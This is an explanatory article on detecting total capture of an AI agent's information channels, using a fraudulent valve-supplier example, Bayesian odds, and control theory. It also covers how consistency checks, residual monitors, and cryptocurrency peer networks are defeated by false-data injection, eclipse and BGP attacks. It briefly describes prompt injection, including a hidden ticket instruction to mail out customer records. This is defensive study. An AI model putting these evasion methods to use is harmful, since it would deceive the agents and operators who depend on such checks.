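# How an AI agent can tell that its entire information environment has been captured

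## What does it mean for an agent's information to be captured?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It searches the web, queries databases, reads files, sends messages, and chooses its next step based on the results. Its information environment is captured when one hostile party controls everything the tools return. The agent can then reason without error and still believe or do what that party wants. It may have to detect the capture using only inputs that party wrote. Engineers of computer networks and satellite receivers have worked on versions of this problem for years.

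Suppose a fraudster invents a firm that sells valves, and a manufacturer asks its AI purchasing agent to check the firm before buying from it for the first time. The agent searches the web and finds the firm's site, two trade articles and a page of reviews, all created by the fraudster. It looks the firm up in an online supplier database, which the fraudster also runs, and finds a founding year of 2014, sixty employees and no complaints. It then uses a voice tool to call three supposed past customers, and the fraudster answers each call and confirms prompt delivery. Everything matches, down to the founding year, so the agent recommends the purchase.

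The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 2026) reports that scammers use AI to mass-produce copies of real online stores, and that shoppers' AI agents often cannot tell the difference. PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* describes a purchasing agent that reads prices from a compromised supplier site and may send the order to a fraudulent vendor. In SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks imagines an agent whose search results repeatedly praise one supplier and cast doubt on its competitors. The valve fraudster goes further by controlling everything the agent reads.

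### The terms

Here, an *agent* is any system that takes in information, decides and acts, usually an AI model that uses tools. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the manufacturer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals in nearly the same way, as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It does not count search results or tool outputs as principals. A *channel* is any route by which information reaches the agent, such as a search tool, a sensor, another computer on a network or a message from the principal.

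An agent's information is *captured* when one adversary controls every channel the agent relies on for a question. Capture applies to particular questions. A fraudster who writes everything the agent reads about one valve supplier doesn't control what it reads about exchange rates. Capture also depends only on the channels the agent uses. The agent is captured on the valve supplier even though it could have checked the government's company register, which the fraudster does not run. The less an agent reads, the easier it is to capture. If an agent judges a shop only by the shop's own website, whoever built the website has captured the agent without any special skill.

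The company register would have been an *independent channel*, meaning one that the adversary does not control and that does not draw on the channels the agent wants to check. An honest channel can still fail the second condition. If a respectable trade newsletter gives the firm's founding year as 2014 because its editor looked the year up in the fraudster's database, the newsletter adds no evidence that the year is correct.

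### What capture is not

A faulty source makes errors without an adversary causing them, as when a database entry goes stale, a sensor drifts, or a clerk types the wrong year. Such errors rarely coincide across sources. If two unconnected databases each have the wrong founding year for one firm in twenty, both will be wrong about only about one firm in 400, and even then they will rarely show the same wrong year. Comparing the two databases therefore reveals most of the errors.

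*Poisoning* places false material in part of what an agent reads but leaves true material available. In *AgentLSD* (2026), for example, agents solve capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver looks for a security hole, and an adversary plants misleading clues among the files before the run begins. The adversary cannot change the model, its instructions or its tools, so the real hole is still there and the agent can test a false clue against it. The adversary in *PIPES* (2026) has even less control. It can change only one component of one tool response, such as a product description that a merchant can edit, and everything around that component stays the same.

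Consumer chatbots encounter poisoned information daily. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi with questions about some 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When a fake site impersonated a retailer still in business, the retailer's real site was available for comparison.

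Whether an agent's information is poisoned or captured depends on what the agent takes in. SecurityWeek cites an experiment on a system that answers questions from a library of documents. Five specially written texts per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer about 90% of the time, although the library held millions of legitimate texts. Measured against the whole library, this is a very small amount of poisoning. But such a system reads only the few passages that its search step fetches, and if the attacker wrote all of those, the system is captured for that question, whatever else the library contains.

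Prompt injection differs from capture, though the same adversary may use both. In prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2022, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The model follows them because its instructions and its data arrive in one undivided stream. A support ticket, for example, might carry a hidden instruction to fetch customer records and mail them to an outside address. Capture requires no such instructions. The fraudster arranges the evidence so that approving the valve supplier is the sensible conclusion, without ever telling the agent to approve it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between attacks that issue commands and attacks that present false evidence.

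The distinction between injected instructions and false data matters because a defence against the first does not protect against the second. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instructions inside a document or a tool result as information, not as commands it must follow. An agent that kept this rule perfectly would ignore a line in a search result that ordered it to approve the supplier. It would still take in the supplier's invented trading history, because that is information rather than an instruction. Their rule for false data is softer. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is sound advice for ordinary work, but under capture the adversary hides the evidence of a fault.

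Attackers can also chain the two. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on manipulated environments, stresses that an attacker can combine different kinds of trap. For instance, an injected command that steers the agent to one supplier database leaves the attacker fewer channels to control.

### Why comparing sources can fail

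Comparing sources can reveal only disagreements between them. A faulty source or poisoned material conflicts with the accurate information around it, so an agent that reads widely has a fair chance of noticing. In the valve case, the agent's three telephone calls all reached the same person, so there was no conflict to notice.

Comparing sources is still worthwhile, because an adversary who has to keep a website, a database and three customers consistent may slip and leave a contradiction. But the agent should not treat the absence of contradictions as proof that the sources are honest, since a careful adversary would leave none either.

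Four older kinds of attack have this structure. An *eclipse attack* cuts a computer off from a network by controlling all its connections to it. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many by creating false identities. In *spoofing*, an attacker sends forged signals that a receiver or sensor takes for real ones. Coordinated disinformation spreads one false story through outlets or accounts that look separate but work under common direction. In each, the false inputs support each other, so a victim who checks one against another is reassured. An eclipse attack is capture in the strict sense for any question the computer can answer only through the network, while the other three amount to capture only when they leave the victim no honest input to rely on.

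### Why agents trust what their tools return

In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank lives in a constructed town and believes it is the real world. Zhan and colleagues say that tool-using agents have a "Truman Show Problem" because they accept what their environment returns as the truth. They describe a "trust gap" between developers' assumption that tool outputs are accurate and the fact that those outputs can be tampered with. Benchmarks measure whether an agent uses its tools well, on the assumption that the tools return true results.

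Their formal model is short. An agent $\mathcal{A}$ turns a question $q$ and an environment $e$, meaning everything its tools return, into an answer. The adversary replaces $e$ with an altered version $\tau(e)$, and the attack works if

$$\mathcal{A}(q,\tau(e)) \neq \mathcal{A}(q,e).$$

Only an outsider can make that comparison, because the agent sees $\tau(e)$ and never $e$. In the model, the agent can look for internal contradictions or express doubt, but it has no independent channel. The model therefore describes capture, even though the experiments built on it falsify only part of what the agents read.

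Some of this trust is deliberate. Language models make things up, and the standard remedy is to have them look facts up and defer to what they find. Zhan and colleagues call the result a "Grounding Paradox", because the deference that reduces fabrication also exposes the agent to whoever controls the sources. They add that training tends to discourage models from questioning information they are given. They also cite earlier work in which models spotted inconsistencies in tool outputs when explicitly prompted to look. Some of the credulity therefore seems to be a habit that can be changed, although prompting cannot give an agent an information channel it lacks.

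Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier reach a similar view from military theory in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025). The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Analyses of that loop traditionally assumed trusted inputs. An AI agent runs the same loop, but it observes the open internet, where adversaries can write. For Boyd, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster than they could. An AI agent's adversary can supply the observations themselves, and running the loop faster only leaves the agent less time to check them. Stopping the model from making things up doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that interprets false inputs accurately still ends up wrong. The designer can't simply shut the adversary out, because access to the whole web is the reason for having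 the agent.

The essay goes too far when it says that, unlike text, which can claim anything, the radar returns Boyd's pilots relied on "couldn't lie about physics". Stealth and jamming fooled radar, as the essay immediately concedes, and satellite signals can also be forged. The essay also goes too far in saying that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader replied under the essay that people do so all the time: hospitals and shops are more dependable than the fallible individuals who staff them. The reader is right as long as the individuals fail separately. That condition no longer holds when one adversary is behind every part, so whether any channels are independent matters much more than how many there are.

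### Weighing a suspicion

An agent that wonders whether it is under capture needs a way to turn clues into a degree of belief. Bayes' rule provides one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Write $C$ for capture and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}.$$

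The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of capture after the agent considers the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, calculated from the *capture prior*, the probability the agent assigns to capture before considering this evidence. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the evidence is under capture than without it.

Suppose one supplier check in a hundred happens under capture, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The agent notices that all three past customers used the same odd phrase on the phone, "never a late pallet". Say this happens in 40% of checks under capture, because the fraudster works from a script, and in 2% of the others, because honest customers sometimes repeat a firm's slogan. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 99, and the probability of capture is 20/119, about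 17%.

Of 10,000 checks, 100 take place under capture, and the phrase appears in 40 of those. It also appears in 198 of the 9,900 honest checks. An agent that hears the phrase therefore has a 40 in 238 chance of being captured, or about 17%. Many people expect a higher figure from evidence that is twenty times more likely under capture.

The probability of capture depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence gives a probability of about 2% with prior odds of 1 to 999, and about 69% with prior odds of 1 to 9. No single prior suits every agent. Zhan and colleagues judge that tampering with tool outputs is most feasible when agents choose third-party tools by their descriptions or search libraries that accept user contributions, less feasible when agents search the web, and least feasible when agents are limited to a fixed set of interfaces.

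A second clue multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. With a likelihood ratio of 20, it would raise the odds from 20:99 to 400:99, or about 80%. Finding "never a late pallet" in two of the online reviews would raise them much less. If the phrase is a slogan, honest reviewers had the same reason to use it as honest customers on the telephone, so most of this evidence has already been counted.

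The same arithmetic applies to the three references. Suppose an honest past customer gives a good report 80% of the time if the supplier is sound and 20% of the time if it is not. Each good report then multiplies the odds that the supplier is sound by 4, and three independent ones multiply them by 64. Under capture, the fraudster gives good reports whether or not the supplier is sound. Both probabilities are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many reports the fraudster gives.

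## Can complete capture be detected from the inside?

The agent can't learn anything about the supplier from the fraudster's good references, but it might still learn from them that it is dealing with a fraudster. No test can reveal this unless the inputs the fraudster supplies differ in some way from those an honest environment would produce.

### The basic limit

Let $z$ be everything the agent has taken in, including its order and timing. Let $P_0(z)$ be the probability of receiving $z$ without capture, and $P_1(z)$ the probability under capture. If the adversary can arrange that $P_1(z)=P_0(z)$ for every $z$, the likelihood ratio is 1 no matter what the agent receives or how much it reads, so an agent that initially assigned capture a probability of 1% will still assign it 1%.

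A cleverer test would not help either. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) uses as its starting point, says that for any given rate of false alarms, the test that misses least is one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. A proof in *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on catching the mistakes of classifiers, shows how small the errors can get. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability of a miss, then for the best test

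$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any one event.

The phrase "never a late pallet" turned up in 40% of captured checks and 2% of honest ones. An agent that raises the alarm whenever it hears the phrase has a false alarm rate of 2% and misses 60% of captures. These error rates add up to 62%, which is 100% minus the 38-point gap between 40% and 2%. If the fraudster learns to use the phrase in only 2% of calls, the false alarm rate is still 2%, but the agent misses 98% of captures. It would do as well by ignoring the calls and raising the alarm in a random 2% of checks.

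An adversary who wants something can rarely match $P_0$ exactly. Suppose the supplier looks sound in half of all honest checks and in every captured one. Looking sound then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability of capture from 1% to about 2%. This evidence is weak, but it gets stronger when the adversary needs the agent to believe something unusual. If a demand for a full year's payment today occurs in one in 1,000 honest checks and one in ten captured checks, the ratio is 100, and the probability of capture rises from 1% to about 50%.

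### Undetectable attacks in control theory

Engineers who protect power grids and waterworks reached the same limit without using probabilities. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a plant under attack by two equations:

$$E\dot{x}(t)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+Du(t).$$

Here $x$ is the plant's state, such as the water levels in its tanks, and $y$ is the list of sensor readings. The attacker's interference is $u$, which changes the plant through $B$ and the readings through $D$. The matrices $E$, $A$ and $C$ describe how the plant works. A monitor is a procedure that uses the readings to decide whether an attack is under way. A static monitor judges the readings at each moment separately. A dynamic monitor also uses the plant's laws of motion and the whole history of readings, and an active monitor adds test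 signals.

Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if every monitor of the same class misses it. Write $y(x_0,u,t)$ for the readings at time $t$ when the plant starts in state $x_0$ under attack $u$. An attack is undetectable exactly when there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$y(x_1,u,t)=y(x_2,0,t)\quad\text{at every time } t.$$

During the attack, the plant's readings are the same as those of an untouched plant that started in a different state. A monitor is a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same readings, so no monitor, however well designed, can raise the alarm during the attack without also raising it at the untouched plant.

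The adversary can supply the readings of any plant in normal operation and doesn't have to reproduce those this plant would really have given. The valve fraudster has the same freedom, since there is no real supplier to imitate and any believable one will do.

A monitor that tracks the plant over time is harder to fool. A static monitor misses every attack that acts only on the plant's dynamics, but to fool a dynamic monitor, the false readings must obey the plant's laws of motion at every instant. Pasqualetti and colleagues still found attacks that do this, including one that steals water from a reservoir in a model supply network. They assume that the plant is linear, so that effects add, and that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the plant's matrices and its full state at all times. An attack that is undetectable without sensor noise stays undetectable with it, and the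 attacker can also hide small changes in the noise.

These monitors at least have a model of how the plant works. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove that a detector with stored data but no trusted model can't certify that the data are clean, even if the attacker can reach only one sensor's records. For example, suppose a gauge's true reading is the water level plus half the pressure. An attacker who subtracts half the pressure from its records leaves data identical to those from an untampered plant whose gauge shows the level alone. With a known model, spare sensors can expose such tampering. An AI agent on the open web usually has no such model, because nobody has written down the law that connects a firm's website to its reviews.

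### How to beat a consistency check

Power companies have long checked their meters against one another, and the method shows exactly what agreement between sources is worth. An operator has $m$ meter readings $z$ and wants to know $n$ quantities $x$ that describe the grid. The two are linked by

$$z=Hx+e,$$

where $H$ is a matrix fixed by the grid's layout and $e$ is measurement error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the operator picks the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, meaning the one that makes the sum of squared errors smallest, with more weight on the more accurate meters. What remains unexplained, $z-H\hat{x}$, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the operator concludes that some readings are bad.

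For example, three thermometers in one room read 20.1, 19.9 and 20.0 degrees. The only unknown is the room's temperature, and $H$ is a column of three ones. The best fit is the average, 20.0, and the residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which form a vector of length about 0.14. The alarm threshold is 0.5.

If an attacker adds 5 degrees to the first thermometer's reading, the three readings become 25.1, 19.9 and 20.0. The average rises to 21.7 and the residual grows to about 4.2, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker adds 5 degrees to all three, the readings become 25.1, 24.9 and 25.0. The average is now 25.0, which is wrong by 5 degrees, but the residuals are still 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so they do not trigger the alarm.

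Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Suppose the attacker adds $a=Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any error the attacker would like to see in the estimate. The estimate moves to $\hat{x}+c$, and the new residual is

$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}.$$

The new residual equals the old one, so if the true readings passed, the false ones pass too. In the thermometer case, $c$ is 5 and $a$ is 5 on every instrument.

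The attacker had to reach every thermometer, but in a power grid a few meters are enough. Each meter depends on only a small part of the network, so someone who wants to falsify one quantity has to alter only the meters that quantity affects. In a standard test model with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error in a chosen quantity by altering ten meters. An attacker who would accept any error in any quantity needs to alter only four. The other meters still give correct readings, which don't conflict with the false value because they don't depend on the falsified quantity.

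The attacker does need to know $H$. Power companies keep it secret, though Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial map of the North American grid and satellite photographs reveal a good deal about it. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker on a simulated 14-junction grid. Their residual check caught 99% of crude changes to the readings but only 7% of attacks of the form $a=Hc$, barely above its 6% false alarm rate. An attacker with partial knowledge of the layout was easier to catch than one who changed a single reading blindly, because the partly informed attack altered many readings in ways that were inconsistent with one another.

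An attacker sometimes needs only rough knowledge of a system to get past its checks. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) examines a check that compares two data channels of a surgical robot. An attacker who knows the factor linking the two channels can alter both without changing the check's score. The paper concludes that an estimate within 10% of the true factor is sufficient, and that an attacker could get one from a public dataset. That conclusion is a little strong, because the check still had some power against an estimate that accurate. Its detection performance was just under 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

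### How many sensors can lie

If the attacker adds 5 degrees to two of the three thermometers, the three read 25.1, 24.9 and 20.0. The residual is about 4.1, so the alarm sounds. But detecting a problem takes less information than identifying the true reading. Here the untampered thermometer fits worst, so an operator who discards the worst-fitting reading will throw away the only true one.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, showed that a plant's true state can be recovered from $p$ sensors only if fewer than $p/2$ are compromised. Suppose an attacker may control any two of four sensors. If two sensors indicate one state and the other two indicate another, the data are the same whichever pair is compromised. For almost all systems, any number below $p/2$ can be tolerated, so the state can be recovered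 with four compromised sensors out of ten, or five out of eleven.

The result holds only if the receiver knows the linear model of the plant, the sensors are free of noise, and the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout. The false readings can be arbitrarily large. Most importantly, to tolerate $q$ compromised sensors, any difference between two possible states must affect the readings of more than $2q$ sensors.

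That last condition can make the guarantee far weaker than "fewer than half" suggests. In the power grids that Liu and colleagues studied, some changes of state affect only four meters. $2q$ must be less than four, so $q$ can be at most 1. For a single snapshot of a grid with 1,122 meters, exact recovery is guaranteed against only one dishonest meter. In mathematics, "almost all systems" excludes special cases, which here include networks where most meters are unaffected by most events.

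An agent that trusts the majority of its sources relies on something like this bound. A plant's owner knows how many sensors it has, and an attacker cannot add more, but a fraudster can put up ten more websites in an afternoon.

### Demons and fraudsters

Descartes described a form of complete capture in the *First Meditation* (1641), where he imagined an evil demon that deceives him in all his beliefs. Rebus Community's *Skepticism* compares this with a modern version, in which scientists feed a brain in a vat the experiences of an ordinary life. *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (Huemer, 2016) defines a sceptical scenario as a possible situation in which everything might appear as it does now but most of our beliefs in some broad area would be false. If the deception is perfect, an agent's observations are equally likely whether or not it has been captured. The likelihood ratio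 is therefore 1 by construction, and the observations give the agent no evidence either way.

Huemer replies that our experience is improbable under the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, because scientists could feed a brain almost anything and would be unlikely to choose this particular, orderly life. A sceptic can add that the scientists want exactly this life. But as Huemer explains in a discussion on Econlib, this lowers the hypothesis's prior probability by at least the factor by which it raises the likelihood of our experience.

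The same calculation keeps an agent from inventing conspiracies. Suppose fraudulent and honest firms both claim founding years spread evenly over the same twenty years. A founding year of 2014 then has a probability of 1 in 20 either way, so it isn't evidence of fraud. An agent could imagine a fraudster who always picks 2014, but only one fraudster in twenty would be of that kind, so the probability that a fraudster claims 2014 is still 1 in 20.

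Huemer's argument gives less reason to dismiss fraud than to dismiss a deceiving demon. A demon might show its victim anything, but a fraudster selling valves will reliably pose as a sound valve supplier, so the fraud hypothesis predicts the evidence well without modification. Its prior is also firmer, because a purchasing department can count how many of its past suppliers turned out to be fake. No such count can correct the figure of about 1% that Eric Schwitzgebel, in *1% Skepticism*, assigns to all radically sceptical scenarios together.

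The impossibility proofs are correct, but they describe a nearly unlimited opponent, and real adversaries have limits. A fraudster has limited money, a deadline, and no knowledge of what the agent wrote in its notes last month. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that most research assumes an attacker with full knowledge because this gives a useful worst case, while real attackers know at most part of the system.

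### Five things that can break the symmetry

So far $z$ has included only what the adversary sends. An agent also has memories $m$ and secrets $k$ from before the capture, and it takes actions $a$. To stay hidden, the adversary needs

$$P_1(z\mid m,k,a)=P_0(z\mid m,k,a)$$

for every combination of them. It must therefore write every part of $z$ and be able to afford whatever an honest world would have supplied. It must also fit $m$ and $k$ without having seen them, and $a$ without having foreseen it. The equality can fail because of an uncontrolled channel, a cost the adversary cannot pay, a secret or key held from before, memory from before the capture, or the agent's own unpredictable actions.

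An uncontrolled channel, such as the government's company register, is the most direct of these. Suppose the register lacks one in 200 genuine suppliers, because of late filing or misspelt names, and 95 in 100 invented ones. A missing entry is then 190 times as likely if the supplier is invented, and it raises a 1% suspicion to about 66%. Shinohara and colleagues found something similar for industrial plants. An operator who has some protected records and can take clean new measurements can, under certain conditions, reconstruct exactly what the tampered records used to contain. But the channel is only reliable if the adversary can't tamper with any part of it. A fraudster who controls the agent's internet connection can serve it a forged register.

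A test can help detect capture when an honest party can pass it easily and an adversary can't. For example, the agent could order fifty valves and have an engineer test them, which a real manufacturer could supply routinely but a fraudster with no valves would struggle to provide. For control systems, *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) measures this difficulty as the smallest number of actuators and unprotected sensors an attacker must take over to interfere with a given component undetected. Some components can't be interfered with undetected, however many the attacker takes over. The protection also depends on what the attacker stands to gain, since a fraudster who expects two million dollars will be willing to buy fifty real valves.

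A secret or key lets the agent recognise a message that the adversary could not have written. If the manufacturer gave the agent a list of single-use six-digit codes before it started work, a forger guessing the next code would succeed one time in a million. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies the idea to machinery. A hidden attack requires both access to the system and knowledge of how it works, and a secret code can deny the attacker that knowledge. A correct code proves who sent a message, but the sender may still be mistaken, and an adversary who can't forge the message may be able to block it.

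An agent's memory can help it detect capture even if the memory isn't secret. An agent that saved a copy of the supplier database last month can see that a firm supposedly founded in 2014 was not in it. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector that learns from earlier operation which combinations of grid conditions normally occur together. It caught attacks that left the residual unchanged. On a simulated grid with 118 junctions, it detected every attack that moved its target by 0.05 degrees or more per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step it detected 48%, compared with 14% for a test that only forecasts the next value. An adversary can therefore still evade the detector by moving slowly enough or by keeping the false conditions within the normal pattern. The memory must also predate the capture. A language model remembers a great deal from its training, but its training data may include false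 material that a fraudster published early enough.

The agent's own actions help it detect capture if the adversary cannot prepare for them. Suppose the supplier's records list forty past customers and the fraudster has people answering five of the numbers. If the agent picks three customers at random, the chance that all three calls reach the fraudster's people is about one in a thousand. Random checks work against an adversary who has to prepare the answers in advance, including one who replays old recordings. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for linear plants, test signals never remove the undetectable attacks, even if the attacker doesn't know the signals. The attacker lets the plant respond normally to the test and adds a distortion that would be invisible without the test too. A fraudster could do much the same by forwarding all the agent's questions to a genuine valve maker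 and changing only the bank details.

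## How can a computer cut off from its network find out?

A computer on the Bitcoin network gets its information about payments from other computers there. An adversary who carries out an eclipse attack on it therefore decides which payments it sees. Bitcoin shows more clearly than most systems how the victim can notice. The useful tests either measure something the adversary lacks the resources to fake or use information from outside the network.

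### Peers, blocks and work

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank behind it. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each hold a copy of the payment record. Each node connects to other nodes, its peers, and they pass new payments to one another. About every ten minutes a batch of payments, called a block, joins the record. Each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so the blocks form a chain, and nobody can change an old block without redoing all the later ones.

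Producing a block requires *proof of work*. The producer, called a miner, has to try enormous quantities of numbers to find one that brings the block's fingerprint below a target. Anyone else can check the answer with a single calculation. After every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software resets the target to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. When two chains conflict, nodes follow the one with more total work. As long as honest miners have most of the computing power, their chain outgrows any rival.

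A careful seller waits until six more blocks follow the one containing the payment, which takes about an hour. Phone wallets and other light clients store only the 80-byte block headers. A client can check the proof of work from these headers, but it asks a full node for proof that a particular payment is in a block.

### How an eclipse comes about

A new node contacts a few addresses built into its software, receives lists of other nodes, and saves them in an address table. The attacker sends it many more addresses, all for machines the attacker runs. This does little harm while the node keeps its existing connections. But when the node restarts, after an update or a power cut, it picks new peers from the table. The attacker's machines also connect to the node and fill its slots for incoming connections. The node is eclipsed once every slot leads to the attacker.

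The attacker can then pay the node's owner with coins already spent elsewhere. As Bitcoin Optech's *Eclipse attacks* explains, the victim never sees the true chain, so the attacker has unlimited time to mine a false one, even with a small share of the network's computing power. The attacker can also stop the victim's payments from reaching the network.

*Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker with enough internet addresses could cut Bitcoin nodes off from the rest of the network, and it proposed countermeasures. Bitcoin's developers have since reworked the address tables. Bitcoin Optech lists other defences, including choosing peers from different network operators and using "anchor" connections, which a node remembers and restores after a restart. The 2015 attack is mostly no longer a threat to Bitcoin, but other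 networks have turned out to be vulnerable to versions of it.

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, publishes an official list of nodes, compiled by a program called a crawler that visits the network several times a day. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, got their own machines onto this list using only 28 internet addresses over 100 days. They also filled the free slots of honest nodes before the victim restarted, so that it would find those nodes full. This raised the success rate of redirecting the victim's outgoing connections from 45% to 95%. They ran the attack on a test network, but their measurements suggest it would also work on the main network, where more than 80% of the public nodes they scanned had ten or fewer free slots. Although the list's publisher is trustworthy, a defender can't treat the list as an independent channel,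 because anyone can get onto it by keeping a machine online and answering the crawler.

*Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes over the connections of nodes in Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, even when those nodes accept no incoming connections. About 81% of the nodes observed in the study were of this kind, sitting behind home routers or firewalls, and were thought to be safer because an attacker can't connect to them directly. The attacker instead fills the address lists of nodes that do accept connections, and these pass the bad addresses on in their routine updates. A Monero node replaces one of its 12 outgoing connections about every 101 seconds, so the attacker's nodes gradually replace its honest peers. The takeover was complete within 27 minutes in an emulated network of 1,200 nodes, and within 8 seconds for newly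 installed nodes on the live network.

A Monero node in this position can't recover by waiting, because every new address it receives comes from the attacker and no honest node can connect to it. It needs a contact from outside the network, such as an address its owner wrote down earlier. The same is true of an AI agent that finds new sources only by following links from the sources it already has.

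### When the peers are honest and the route is not

A node can be eclipsed even when its table contains only the addresses of honest peers. *Eclipsing Bitcoin Nodes with BGP Interception Attacks*, published in 2025 by a researcher writing under the name cedarctic, describes how to do this by diverting the node's traffic. Internet operators tell each other which ranges of addresses they can deliver to using BGP, a protocol that doesn't authenticate these announcements. An attacker who runs an operator, or breaks into one, can announce routes to the victim's peers. The attacker then receives traffic meant for those peers and can read, delay or drop it before forwarding the rest.

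Routers prefer an announcement that covers a smaller range of addresses. If the rightful owner hasn't published an authorisation that rules out smaller ranges, an attacker can announce one and routers will choose it over the genuine route. cedarctic estimated that 41% of the address ranges with Bitcoin nodes are vulnerable to this, though another contributor to the discussion objected that operators' filters would stop some of the false announcements. For the other ranges, the attacker has to announce the same range as the owner, and each router chooses between the two routes, largely by distance. All the reachable Bitcoin nodes are in 4,551 ranges. An attacker who worked through every range over ten days would add 0.23% to the normal volume of announcements, which is easy to overlook.

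In a test, cedarctic emulated a few operators with a gateway to the real internet and intercepted all the connections of one node, cedarctic's own. Choosing more varied peers would not have helped, because the traffic to all of them ran through one place.

### The time between blocks

An attacker who has eclipsed a node can show it anything except blocks that nobody has mined. If the attacker has a share $q$ of the network's mining power, blocks on the false chain arrive every $10/q$ minutes on average. An attacker with a tenth of the power mines one every 100 minutes, so the six blocks a careful seller waits for take about ten hours instead of one.

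The victim needs only a clock to notice this, but honest blocks don't arrive like trains. Each attempt at mining succeeds or fails at random, so the time to the next block follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that an honest gap lasts longer than $t$ minutes is

$$P(\text{gap}>t)=e^{-t/10}.$$

The honest network produces about 144 blocks a day. Multiplying that by the probability gives how often a node would raise a false alarm.

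| Gap longer than | Chance for one honest gap | How often it happens honestly | Chance for one gap if the attacker has 10% of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 7 times a day | 74% |
| 1 hour | 0.25% | every 3 days | 55% |
| 2 hours | 0.0006% | every 3 years | 30% |
| 3 hours | 0.0000015% | every 1,250 years | 17% |

Suppose one check in 10,000 takes place during an eclipse by an attacker who mines nothing, so that no blocks arrive. After an hour without a block, the likelihood ratio is $e^{6}$, about 400, and the probability of an eclipse rises to only 4%, so a seller who concludes that it is eclipsed will usually be wrong. After two hours, the ratio is $e^{12}$, about 163,000, and the probability is 94%.

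Alangot, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2020) developed a practical version of this test in *Decentralized Lightweight Detection of Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin Clients*. They checked the exponential formula against a year of real blocks. It fitted well overall, but very long gaps were more common than it predicts, partly because mining power changes between adjustments of the target. In late 2018, for example, mining power fell by about 1% a day for a month, which slowed block production. To be safe, they assumed an average of 12 minutes between blocks instead of 10, and set alarms at 55, 110 and 165 minutes since the last block. On that assumption, the probabilities that a gap reaches these alarms without an attack are about 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million respectively.

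If blocks come every ten minutes on average, the 110-minute alarm goes off falsely about every 14 months and the 165-minute alarm less than once in 250 years. If they come every 12 minutes, the false alarms come about every 80 days and every 21 years. This is why Alangot and colleagues say that a client needs two to three hours to be fairly sure of an attack. The table's figure of 1,250 years shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that mining power never changes.

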